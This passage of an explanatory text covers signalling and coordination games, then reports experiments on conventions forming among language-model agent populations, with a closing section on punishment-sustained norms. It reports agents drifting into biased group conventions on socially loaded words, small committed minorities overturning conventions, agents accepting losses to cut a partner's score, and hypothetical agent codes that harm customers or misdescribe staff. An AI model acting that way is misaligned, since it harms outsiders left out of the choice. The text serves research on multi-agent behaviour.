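If everyone uses the first code, two agents that follow it each earn 1, and a newcomer with any other strategy earns less against them. The code therefore passes the first condition of the stability test. If everyone instead sends A and restarts the database, they all earn 1/2. A newcomer that uses the first code also earns 1/2 against them, in either role, so the first condition gives a tie. But two newcomers each earn 1 when they meet, while a member of the original population still earns 1/2 against a newcomer, so the code can spread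 and the pooling strategy fails the test.

Swapping the names A and B turns one signalling system into the other and leaves every payoff unchanged, so nothing in the game favours either code. Huttegger proved that under the replicator dynamics almost every starting mix of the 16 strategies leads to one of these two systems. Their basins of attraction are the same size, so O'Connor's measure gives 1 bit, as it did for the file formats. The choice of code becomes more arbitrary as the number of states, signals and acts grows. Three of each allow six perfect codes, and ten of each allow more than 3.6 million.

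### Learning a code by trial and error

Two agents can also develop a code through reinforcement learning. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) analysed a very simple form. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. Each then puts the ball back, and adds another of the same kind only if they succeeded.

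Here is how the first four rounds might go for the two website agents. The last column shows their chance of fixing the next fault, before they know which fault it will be.

| Round | Fault | Signal | Restart | Fixed? | Chance of fixing the next fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 0.500 |
| 1 | Network | A | Network | Yes | 0.514 |
| 2 | Database | A | Network | No | 0.514 |
| 3 | Database | B | Database | Yes | 0.556 |
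| 4 | Network | A | Network | Yes | 0.587 |

After round 1, the sender's urn for network faults holds two A balls and one B ball. The receiver's urn for signal A holds two network balls and one database ball. At the next network fault, the sender will draw A and the receiver will draw network with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. They can also succeed through signal B, with probability 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. Their total chance of fixing a network fault is therefore 0.61. Their chance of fixing a database fault has dropped to 0.42, because signal A now tends to make the receiver restart the network. The average of the two is 0.514.

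That small advantage then builds on itself. If each fault has been fixed ten times using the same code, every urn holds 11 balls for that code and one for the other, and the pair succeeds 85 per cent of the time. After a hundred successes with each fault, this rises to 98 per cent. A lucky success with the opposite code would lower the pair's chance of success, but if every urn starts with one ball of each kind, the overall chance never falls below one half.

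Argiento and colleagues proved that the share of successes tends to 1 with certainty, and that each code emerges with probability one half. Luck in the early rounds largely decides what A will mean. The players don't need to know that they are playing a game or that a second code exists.

### When one state is more common

The proofs for two signals depend on the two states being equally likely. If 90 per cent of faults are in the database, a receiver that ignores the signal and always restarts the database earns 0.9 on average.

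In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses these probabilities to show how a population can get stuck without a working code. In his example, all receivers restart the database whatever they hear, while half the senders always send A and the other half always send B. A few receivers then start to follow a code in which A means database and B means network. Half the time they hear B from a sender that ignores the fault, and they restart the network, which is right only 10 per cent of the time. They earn 0.5 on average while the other receivers earn 0.9, so they die out. If the two faults were equally common, both kinds of receiver would earn 0.5, and the code could start to spread.

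Huttegger proved that whenever the two probabilities differ, some range of starting points leads to pooling. As the difference grows, the range widens but pooling does less harm. If one probability is 99 per cent, a pair that never communicates misses only one fault in a hundred.

This kind of pooling is less secure than a signalling system. When every receiver ignores the signals, the shares of A-senders and B-senders can drift. If the B-senders disappear by chance, signal B is no longer used. A newcomer can then reserve B for network faults without being misled by anyone. It does as well as the others when it interacts with them, and better when it interacts with its own kind.

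Random switching between strategies can also break up pooling. Skyrms reports a calculation by Hofbauer and Huttegger for small, equal switching rates. If the more common state has a probability below about 0.78, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. Above about 0.79, pooling can last. If receivers switch at random twice as often as senders, pooling is never stable, however unequal the probabilities of the states are. This makes sense because a sender gains by distinguishing between faults only if some receivers respond to its signals.

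The threshold depends on which strategies the model includes. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) also studies a smaller game that excludes senders that ignore the state and receivers that always guess the rarer state. In that game, equal switching rates are enough to remove pooling, whatever the states' probabilities.

These results depend on how much each state contributes to the expected payoff, which reflects both the state's probability and the value of responding to it correctly. If network faults are one-ninth as common as database faults but fixing one is worth nine times as much, the two states contribute equally and pooling is no longer attractive. Skyrms gives the example of predators, which may be rare but are dangerous to ignore.

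Who meets whom also matters. Skyrms finds that when the two states have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, pooling becomes unstable once agents are matched with their own type in about 45 per cent of encounters and with a random partner in the rest. Users of a new code are then misunderstood much less often.

A receiver may also have a safe alternative. In the website example, it could move the site to a backup server, which would have some value whatever the fault. Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, added such an option to simulations with equally likely states. Once its payoff exceeded 0.5, the expected payoff from guessing, some populations settled on it and never developed a code. They also varied how fast each side adapted. Signalling was more likely when senders adapted faster, because they had time to fit their signals to what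 receivers were already doing. Slower senders made pooling more likely, because receivers gave up on the signals first.

### Three or more states

With three states, communication can fail even if the states are equally likely. Suppose the website can also have power faults, and there is a third signal, C. The senders use A for both database and network faults. For power faults, half the senders use B and half use C. The receivers respond to B or C by restoring the power. When they hear A, half the receivers restart the database and half restart the network.

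This is partial pooling, in which two states share one signal and the third has two. Power faults always get fixed and the others get fixed half the time, so everyone earns 2/3 on average. Everyone would earn 1 if they all used a perfect code, but a newcomer that uses one against this population earns only 1/2. Suppose its code is A for database, B for network and C for power. The others restore the power when it sends B for a network fault, and it restarts the network when they send B for a power fault.

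This is consistent with Wärneryd's further finding that only a signalling system can hold its own against newcomers that do equally well. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, explains that Wärneryd's argument covers only populations in which everyone uses the same fixed strategy. It leaves out mixed populations like this one, which newcomers cannot drive out. Pawlowitsch shows that such populations can have two states sharing a signal, or two signals for one state, but they cannot have both an unused signal and a state that receivers never act on, because a newcomer could link the two without losing anything. Partial pooling survives because every signal is already in use.

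How often this happens depends on the process. In simulations of the replicator dynamics with three equally likely states, 4.7 per cent of runs ended in partial pooling and the rest in a signalling system. When the simulations included random switching at a rate of 1 or 0.1 per cent, every run ended close to a signalling system. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but he withdrew the claim after these results.

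Reinforcement learners can get stuck in the same way. Argiento and colleagues had seen this in simulations with three states but could not tell whether the learners were permanently stuck or just learning very slowly. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that, for any number of states and signals, the average payoff tends to rise and settles down. They also showed that learning can end at any code except one in which a state has two signals and at least one of those signals is also used for another state. Partial pooling avoids this overlap, so learning can end there.

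The losses can be much larger in games with more states. Hofbauer and Huttegger describe a form of partial pooling in which the average payoff is 2/n with n states. With ten states, a population could settle on a code that succeeds one time in five, even though a perfect code is possible.

### The game in the laboratory

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Irvine. Each session had six senders and six receivers, paired at random each round. The sender saw one of two symbols, such as @ or !, and sent one of two others, such as # or %. The receiver then guessed which symbol the sender had seen. A game lasted 60 rounds. For two randomly chosen rounds, players received $4 for a success and $1 for a failure.

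The experimenters chose symbols with no obvious order or natural pairing and shuffled their positions on the screen. Players knew the rules but not how likely each symbol was. After each round, they learned only what had happened in their own pair.

| Game | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely states | 4 | All moved towards a signalling system |
| Two states, 70 and 30 per cent | 8 | 7 signalling systems, 1 pooling |
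| Two states, 90 and 10 per cent | 8 | 4 signalling systems, 4 failures |
| Three equally likely states | 10 | 3 signalling systems, 7 without a clear code |

When the two symbols were equally likely, most players were following a common code by round 30. Few groups were perfect, though, and one sender kept sending the same signal for both symbols after all the receivers had learned to tell the signals apart. When one symbol had a 70 per cent chance of appearing, receivers in the seven successful groups were right about 90 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds. Receivers in the group that pooled were right about 70 per cent of the time, as expected if they always guessed the more likely symbol.

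Of the four groups that failed at 90 per cent, one pooled and two came close to pooling. In the fourth, the receivers treated the signals as different although the senders mostly did not, and the receivers would have done better to ignore the signals. These groups also had little chance to learn a signal for the rarer symbol, which came up about six times per sender in a whole game.

None of the groups with three states ended in partial pooling. Almost all succeeded more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and they were still improving when the game stopped, so the seven without a clear code may have run out of time. Bruner and colleagues also simulated groups of 12 reinforcement learners. With two equally likely states, the simulated groups took an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95 per cent of the best possible payoff. With three, they took 43,993.

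The students needed far fewer rounds than the simulated learners, which suggests that they used more than simple reinforcement. They already knew a language, and the instructions called the sender's choice a "signal". Players in the two-state games also played two games in a row, so they may have brought a habit of signalling to the second. The experiment shows that people can build a code quickly with very little feedback, but it is weaker evidence that learners with no experience of communication would be as fast.

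### When sender and receiver want different things

So far, both players have wanted the receiver to act correctly. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues survey what happens when they don't. If the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, an equilibrium analysis that looks for the best outcome for both predicts no communication. If their interests partly overlap, one would expect some of the information to get through, and the right signaling costs may restore the rest.

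In a model by the economist Michael Spence, job candidates know whether they are qualified and employers do not. Every candidate wants to be hired, but employers want only the qualified ones. Employers learn nothing from a signal of quality that takes no money or effort to send, because all candidates send it. They can trust a signal that only qualified candidates can manage to send.

In a hybrid equilibrium between those extremes, some unqualified candidates bluff and some employers believe them. Suppose a quarter of candidates are qualified. A job gives any candidate a payoff of 1, and an employer gets 1 for hiring a qualified candidate or turning away an unqualified one. Sending the signal, such as a certificate, lowers a qualified candidate's payoff by 0.2 and an unqualified candidate's by 0.5.

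All the qualified candidates get the certificate, and so do a third of the unqualified ones. Half of the certificate holders are therefore qualified, so employers are indifferent between hiring a certificate holder and turning one away. They hire half of the certificate holders. An unqualified candidate who bluffs then gains 0.5 on average but also loses 0.5, so bluffing is no better or worse than staying out. Nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

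An employer starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a candidate is qualified. A candidate without a certificate is certainly unqualified, and one with a certificate is equally likely to be either, so the average uncertainty after seeing the signal is 0.5 bits. The signal therefore removes about 38 per cent of the uncertainty, despite the conflict of interest. Yet employers make the right choice three quarters of the time, as often as they would if they turned everyone away. All of the gain goes to the qualified candidates, who average 0.3 after paying for the certificate.

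Raising the certificate's cost slightly for unqualified candidates would not give employers more information. At a cost of 0.8, a third of unqualified candidates would still bluff, and employers would hire 80 per cent of certificate holders instead of half. The certificate can separate the two groups completely only when the cost reaches 1, the value of the job.

Huttegger and colleagues report that populations can reach the hybrid equilibrium under the replicator dynamics. When employers trust the signal more, more candidates bluff, which lowers trust and then bluffing. The population spirals in towards the equilibrium, and in simulations a substantial share of starting points lead there. But an equilibrium in which nobody signals and employers ignore signals is always stable too, even when the costs would allow complete honesty, so setting the right cost for a signal doesn't guarantee that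 anyone will use it.

John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game shows the same pattern in biology. A child wants food whether or not it is hungry, and a parent wants to feed it only if it is. Begging that lowers the child's chance of survival can be honest, but partly honest begging can also persist.

### People outside the game

When interests coincide, the choice between two perfect codes makes no difference to either player. The website agents earn 1 whether A stands for database faults or network faults. This is true whatever they use the code for, but only for the two players in the payoff table.

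Suppose the sender sees whether customers are desperate or have other options, and the receiver sets a high or a low price to match. If the two agents share the profits equally, their game can have the same payoffs as the website game. Which signal means "desperate" is arbitrary, since either code would serve the agents equally well. Customers pay more under both codes, so the harm comes from having a code at all.

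Outsiders can also learn to use a code. *Self-assembling Games* (Barrett and Skyrms, 2015) describes how a third agent can learn to read a sender's signals by reinforcement, acting on them and repeating the actions that succeed. This is usually easier than building a code, because the sender's behaviour is already regular. Vervet monkeys, for example, understand and benefit from the alarm calls of a bird, the superb starling. A rival that learned to read two agents' messages could use them to its own advantage, and codes that suit the agents equally well may differ in how easily the rival can read them.

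An imperfect code can determine which outsiders lose. In the website's partial pooling, database and network faults shared signal A and got fixed half the time, while power faults always got fixed. Suppose each kind of fault affects a different group of customers. The agents would earn 2/3 whichever two faults shared a signal, but the customers affected by those two faults would get them fixed only half the time.

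## Naming conventions among language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can agree on a name after a few dozen games each, even if every agent remembers only its last five games. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed this with the naming game, in which two agents each choose a name and succeed if they choose the same one. With two names, this is the even game with different payoffs.

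### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Each group had 24 agents, all running the same language model. At every step, a program picked two of them at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50.

The prompt gave each agent these rules and the goal of maximising its own points, given how the other player behaved. It also listed the agent's last five games, with both players' letters, the payoffs and the agent's score. The letters appeared in a new random order each time, so no letter benefited from coming first. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group, although an agent's last five games were usually with several different partners.

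Agents started with empty memories, so if all ten letters were equally likely, the first pairs would match one time in ten. Over time one letter became more common, and eventually every agent used it. Groups running Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached this consensus by about population round 15, while groups running the older Llama 2 70B took longer. In the team's later papers, a population round has as many pairings as there are agents, which would make 15 rounds about 30 games per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. An agent gained only by matching its current partner, so the scoring did not reward agreement across the group.

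### How a group comes to prefer one letter

The ten letters were equally good, so each should have become the convention in about one run in ten, but some did so far more often than others. Sometimes this was because individual agents had a favourite. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, those with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A, and their groups settled on A. But groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents did not.

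To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and ran 40 groups with each model.

| Model | Single agents whose first choice was M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

Chance could easily explain the first choices' slight differences from 50 per cent, but not 40 wins out of 40. The entropy of the outcome, by O'Connor's measure, is 0 for the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker evidence of a group preference, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

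The preference arose in the first few games played by agents running Llama 3.1. After one game, these agents nearly always chose the letter their partner had just used. They kept their own letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Q and M were still about equally common at this stage. The imbalance appeared in the third game, when agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped.

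| First game (own letter, partner's letter) | Second game | Chance of now using the partner's latest letter |
|---|---|---|
| M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% (M) |
| Q, M | M, Q | 45.1% (Q) |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 93.6% (M) |
| M, M | M, Q | 84.1% (Q) |

Swapping Q and M turns the first row into the second and the third into the fourth. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both rows of each pair. But an agent that had failed with both letters adopted its partner's latest letter 85 per cent of the time if it was M and 45 per cent if it was Q.

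In all four histories, partners had used each letter once, so an agent that gave both games equal weight would expect Q and M to score the same. When both partners had used the same letter, agents chose that letter at least 98.9 per cent of the time, whether it was Q or M. The preference for M therefore appeared almost entirely when payoffs gave little guidance. Across the eight most likely histories, it raised M's share to 56.3 per cent. Agents then met partners using M more often, so choosing M led to a match more often, and M's lead grew.

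Swapping the labels throughout a history exposes this preference, which a test of single agents with empty memories would have missed. Groups also developed favourites when the names were random six-character strings and when the prompt was rewritten in two other styles.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

A committed minority can sometimes overturn an established convention by always using another name. Suppose that 20 per cent of a large population always uses Q, while the other agents start with M and then use whichever letter most of their last five partners used. About 6 per cent of these ordinary agents will meet at least three committed agents in five games and switch to Q. This raises Q's total share to about 25 per cent, so about 10 per cent of ordinary agents now see mostly Qs, and the change continues until everyone uses Q. If only 15 per cent are committed,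 the change stops with about 6 per cent of ordinary agents using Q. The threshold is about 16.5 per cent, whichever letter the minority uses, because ordinary agents treat the two alike.

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the experiment with language models. They filled every agent's memory with successful games played using one letter, then added agents that always used the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
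|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with larger groups and a memory of three games, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21 per cent of the group could overturn either letter, close to the 25 per cent found in experiments with people. With Llama 2, overturning M took two thirds of the group.

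When agents prefer a letter, it is more likely to become the convention and harder to replace afterwards. Agents that prefer M are more likely to choose it when they see a mixture of letters, so a committed M-user wins over more of them than a committed Q-user would. Llama 3.1 groups that all used Q switched to M without any committed agents.

Some agents must have tried M even though all their remembered games were matches on Q, and often enough to end the Q convention. The payoffs alone give no reason to expect this, because "always Q" is evolutionarily stable here, as in the even game. The even game's two conventions are balanced only if agents make mistakes equally often under both, and these agents did not.

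In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences when they calculated thresholds for large populations choosing between words for emotions. With a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For a different pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. The threshold therefore depends on the model, the word being replaced and the alternative the committed agents use.

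### Larger groups and socially loaded words

A group's choice between Q and M rarely matters to anyone outside the game. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with eleven pairs of words that can matter to outsiders, including "man" and "woman", "Black" and "White", and "straight" and "gay". With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each history, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models, and they made it possible to study groups far too large to run directly.

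In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. Single agents running Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often. The same agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". They leaned towards "straight" over "gay", yet most of their groups settled on "gay". Agents from all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

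The winning word was more predictable in larger groups. Across four increasing sizes of GPT-4o group, the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 per cent. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more. Large Llama groups never reached a consensus when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

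Small groups are unpredictable because a few lucky matches at the start can decide which word wins. In large groups this luck averages out, and since every group starts with empty memories, a large one enters the same basin of attraction each time. For some pairs of words, the losing word would have been stable if everyone had begun with it. It is therefore a workable alternative in Lewis's sense, but it never wins in a large group. The entropy of the outcome is then zero, which is lower than basin sizes alone would suggest.

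The agents earned the same whichever word they settled on, and they used the words only as labels to match, so a group that settled on "gay" was not expressing a view about anyone. But suppose that a hospital's agents keep shared records and need a default pronoun for staff whose sex they don't know. By the same process, they could settle on "his" for every doctor. No agent would lose by it, and the people misdescribed in the records would have had no part in the choice. Testing one agent and finding it neutral would not have revealed the problem.

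### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks where each agent had three neighbours, and varied how many games an agent remembered. In 432 runs with ten letters, agents with longer memories were still using more letters at the end. On networks with short paths between agents, pairs matched 99.6 per cent of the time in the last 50 games if agents remembered two games, and 85.2 per cent if they remembered ten. This is probably because a long memory still includes letters that an agent's neighbours have stopped using.

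In networks with tight clusters, pairs matched about nine times out of ten at every memory length, but different clusters often kept different letters. With a memory of ten games, these networks settled in about 190 games, compared with 615 for the other networks, but ended up more divided. An operator who tracked only how often partners matched could easily miss that the group had no common convention.

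*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests the simulated agents from the study of loaded words on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more agents. When the same agents, with the same payoffs, had only four neighbours each, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

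Network structure affected committed minorities more consistently. Where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, committed agents in the best-connected positions could typically overturn a convention when they made up about 3 per cent of the population. They needed 16 per cent when placed at random and 35 per cent when placed in the least-connected positions. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in sparse networks than in populations where everyone could meet.

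### Agreement without a reward

Agents can reach agreement even when they gain nothing from it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out that the agents were not rewarded for agreeing or told to cooperate.

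For nearly every model, one formula described the chance of choosing the first opinion:

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first opinion's share minus the second's, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which is no more than the majority's current share, so the lead doesn't grow. If β is 3, it joins 77 per cent of the time, and the lead grows. For a group to reach full agreement in a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

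In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents agreed in none. For most models, β fell as groups grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. No such limit appeared in the naming game with Q and M, where an agent's prompt contains five games regardless of group size.

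De Marzo told ScienceAlert that individually aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment supports the claim about conformity, but neither opinion in it was worse than the other, so it doesn't show whether agents would follow a majority into a choice they could see was harmful.

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave agents a reason to disagree. Thirty-six agents on a network had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. If they succeeded, agents assigned the winning colour received £0.20 and the others £0.15. Otherwise, nobody received anything. As in the telephone game, either colour would have worked, but each favoured different agents.

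Six older open models reached consensus in 7.6 per cent of 2,160 games. In six of the same set-ups, the more recent ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, compared with 2 of 1,080 for the open models. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents held out against a majority of their neighbours much less often than the open models' agents did, but they never reached consensus on a network of tight clusters when they couldn't send messages.

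In another set-up, the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. Open models agreed in 26 of 180 games, always on blue. In experiments with people, a well-connected minority has often led the group to adopt its colour. The five agents here could switch colours, unlike the committed agents in the naming game, so the result doesn't conflict with those experiments.

### The training-data objection

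*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models in the 24-agent experiment were reproducing conventions from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg gave a model the experiment's prompt and asked whether the set-up reminded it of any theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. The model recognised a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted that the players would quickly converge on a single action. Barrie and Törnberg also object that consensus is trivial if agents keep whichever name last matched.

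Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original study, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Against a single opponent, it makes sense to stay with the first name that matches. But if every agent in a group did that, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. The groups did agree, so their agents must have given up names that had worked.

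The reply adds that if agents were following a script in which groups converge and then keep their convention, they would not have yielded to a committed minority, and Llama 3.1 groups would not have abandoned the name Q when no committed minority was present. Knowing how coordination games end also doesn't help an agent choose between two equivalent names, and the winning names differed between models.

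This is a good answer to the claim that agents were acting out a memorised ending, but a weaker one to the possibility that they had learned a strategy. Agents that had learned to match their partners' recent choices would reach consensus and also give way to enough committed agents. The reply accepts that agents may know from training that repeating a successful name is sensible, but argues that this would not be a problem. It also acknowledges that training data can spoil other experiments. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects it, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

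The original study's supplement reports results for a version of Llama 3.1 that was trained on text but not to follow instructions. With two random strings as names, this text-only version repeated one after a match 47 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent. The instruction-trained version, playing with Q and M, repeated a matching name 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that having read about coordination games is not enough to make a model reliably repeat a name after a match, although the text-only version may have handled the prompt badly.

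Someone deploying agents will care more about how a group behaves than about where its members learned their strategy. The source of the strategy is more important for the theory, which assumes that agents match each other because they are rewarded for doing so.

### How far payoffs explain the choices

Agents running Llama 3.1 kept a letter after gaining 100 points and usually dropped it after losing 50, as a payoff-maximiser would. But, as in the even game, a copier would have behaved in much the same way. Here, it would have ignored the points and used its partner's last letter.

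Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tried to explain agents' choices by comparing them with two rules. Under the first, called fictitious play, an agent predicts what a partner will do from partners' recent choices and picks the best reply. Under the second, it picks whatever has earned it the most on average. Fictitious play fitted better at every memory length. With these payoffs, however, a letter's expected score under fictitious play is 150b − 50, where b is the share of remembered games in which the partner used that letter. Ranking letters by this score is the same as ranking them by how often partners used them, so an agent that copied its partners without ever seeing the scores would rank them the same way. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that designers should pay more attention to what agents know about each other than to agents' rewards, but the experiment can't support that comparison because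 the rewards never changed.

Where copying and maximising lead to different choices, the evidence for maximising is mixed. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. In the game with red and blue, an agent surrounded by the other colour should switch unless its own colour's chance of success if it holds out is at least three quarters of the other colour's chance if it switches. In one set-up, agents running Qwen 2.5 72B never left their preferred colour in 30 games, so they all earned nothing. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents switched much more readily and earned more, but a strong tendency to follow the majority would produce the same result.

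These agents seem to respond to payoffs mainly by trying to match, and even that may be partly habit. The theory correctly predicts that a group will usually settle on one shared name and that any of several names could become it. It predicts poorly which name wins and how firmly it holds, because those depend on how a particular model responds to particular words. Rewarding mismatches instead of matches would test more directly whether payoffs matter, because an agent that maximises its payoff would then try to differ from its partner, while one that simply copies would keep matching and lose points.

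## How punishment and imitation keep any rule in place

Agents in the file-format and naming games kept to a shared rule because they did better when they matched their partners. With punishment, a group can keep a rule that benefits nobody. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, showed this with a model in their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Their examples included wearing a tie and eating the brains of dead relatives.

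An agent usually loses something by punishing, so it does best if it obeys the rule and leaves the punishing to others. If enough agents do this, agents start to gain by breaking the rule, and the rule collapses. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd 2001) explains that the 1992 model deals with this problem by having agents punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish.

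### When a rule is stable

A simplified version of the model is enough to find the condition. Suppose ten agents share a server. Each one obeys a rule, which lowers its payoff by c, and punishes any agent that breaks the rule or fails to punish when it should. An agent punishes another by refusing its requests for a while, which lowers the punisher's payoff by k and the punished agent's by p. Occasionally an agent breaks the rule by mistake, and the other nine punish it.

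An agent that gives up both obeying and punishing saves c, and it also saves k when someone else makes a mistake. But the other nine agents then punish it, so it loses 9p. Even in a round with a mistake, it cannot gain by giving up if

9p > c + k.

The rule is therefore stable if an agent loses more by being punished than by obeying the rule and punishing others. This condition does not depend on how the rule affects the other agents.

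Two example rules both have c = 2, k = 0.5 and p = 1. The first requires each agent to delete its temporary files after every job, which frees space for the others. The second requires each agent to copy all its status messages to the others, which then have to process them.

| Rule | Cost of obeying | Effect on each of the other nine | Each agent's payoff if all obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 2 | +1 | +7 |
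| Copy messages to everyone | 2 | −1 | −11 |

Under either rule, an agent that gives up saves at most 2.5 and loses 9, so both rules are stable. Every agent would gain 11 if all ten stopped copying messages, but none can gain by stopping alone.

The two rules are also equally hard to start. If five of the other nine agents already obey and punish, an agent that joins them loses 2 by obeying and another 2 by punishing the four that don't. It would lose 5 by staying out, so joining is better. If only four others obey and punish, the agent loses 4.5 by joining and 4 by staying out. The threshold is the same for both rules because an agent receives the benefit or harm from the others' behaviour whether or not it joins them.

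The condition likewise leaves out harm to outsiders. For example, sellers that retaliate against a rival's price cut can keep prices high, however much this costs their customers.

Occasional mistakes help keep punishment going. If nobody ever broke the rule, agents that obeyed but never punished would do as well as those that punished, and could become common by chance. Once too few punishers remained, agents would gain by breaking the rule.

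### Punishing the non-punishers

Strictly, agents must also punish anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd doubt that people do this, and say the endless series seems like "a mathematical trick". Their own model needs only a limited number of levels, because people sometimes copy whatever most others do. If x is the share of people who punish, then from one round to the next x changes by

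x(1 − x)[(1 − α)d + α(2x − 1)].

Here d is how much more punishers earn than non-punishers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight people give to copying the majority rather than higher earners. When α is 0, only earnings matter, as in the replicator dynamics.

Punishers earn less than those who obey but never punish. But when nearly everyone obeys, there is hardly anyone to punish, so the difference is tiny. With the server agents' costs and a mistake rate of one in a hundred, punishment stays common if α is above 0.005. Without punishment, α would have to exceed 0.5 to keep agents obeying.

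Occasions to punish a non-punisher are rarer still, since someone must break the rule by mistake and someone else must then fail to punish them. At some level, even a very weak tendency to conform outweighs the disadvantage of punishing, and punishment at that level keeps the levels below it in place.

The conformity term depends only on how common a behaviour is, so it supports harmful rules as readily as useful ones. Many language models probably conform strongly enough to keep either kind in place, given how readily they followed the majority in naming games.

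### Competition between groups

The main reply is that groups compete, and those with better rules tend to win. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, accept that punishment and reputation can stabilise anything from "ruthless spite to prosocial cooperation" within a group, so different groups can settle on different rules. They argue that rules that make a group more competitive will then spread to other groups.

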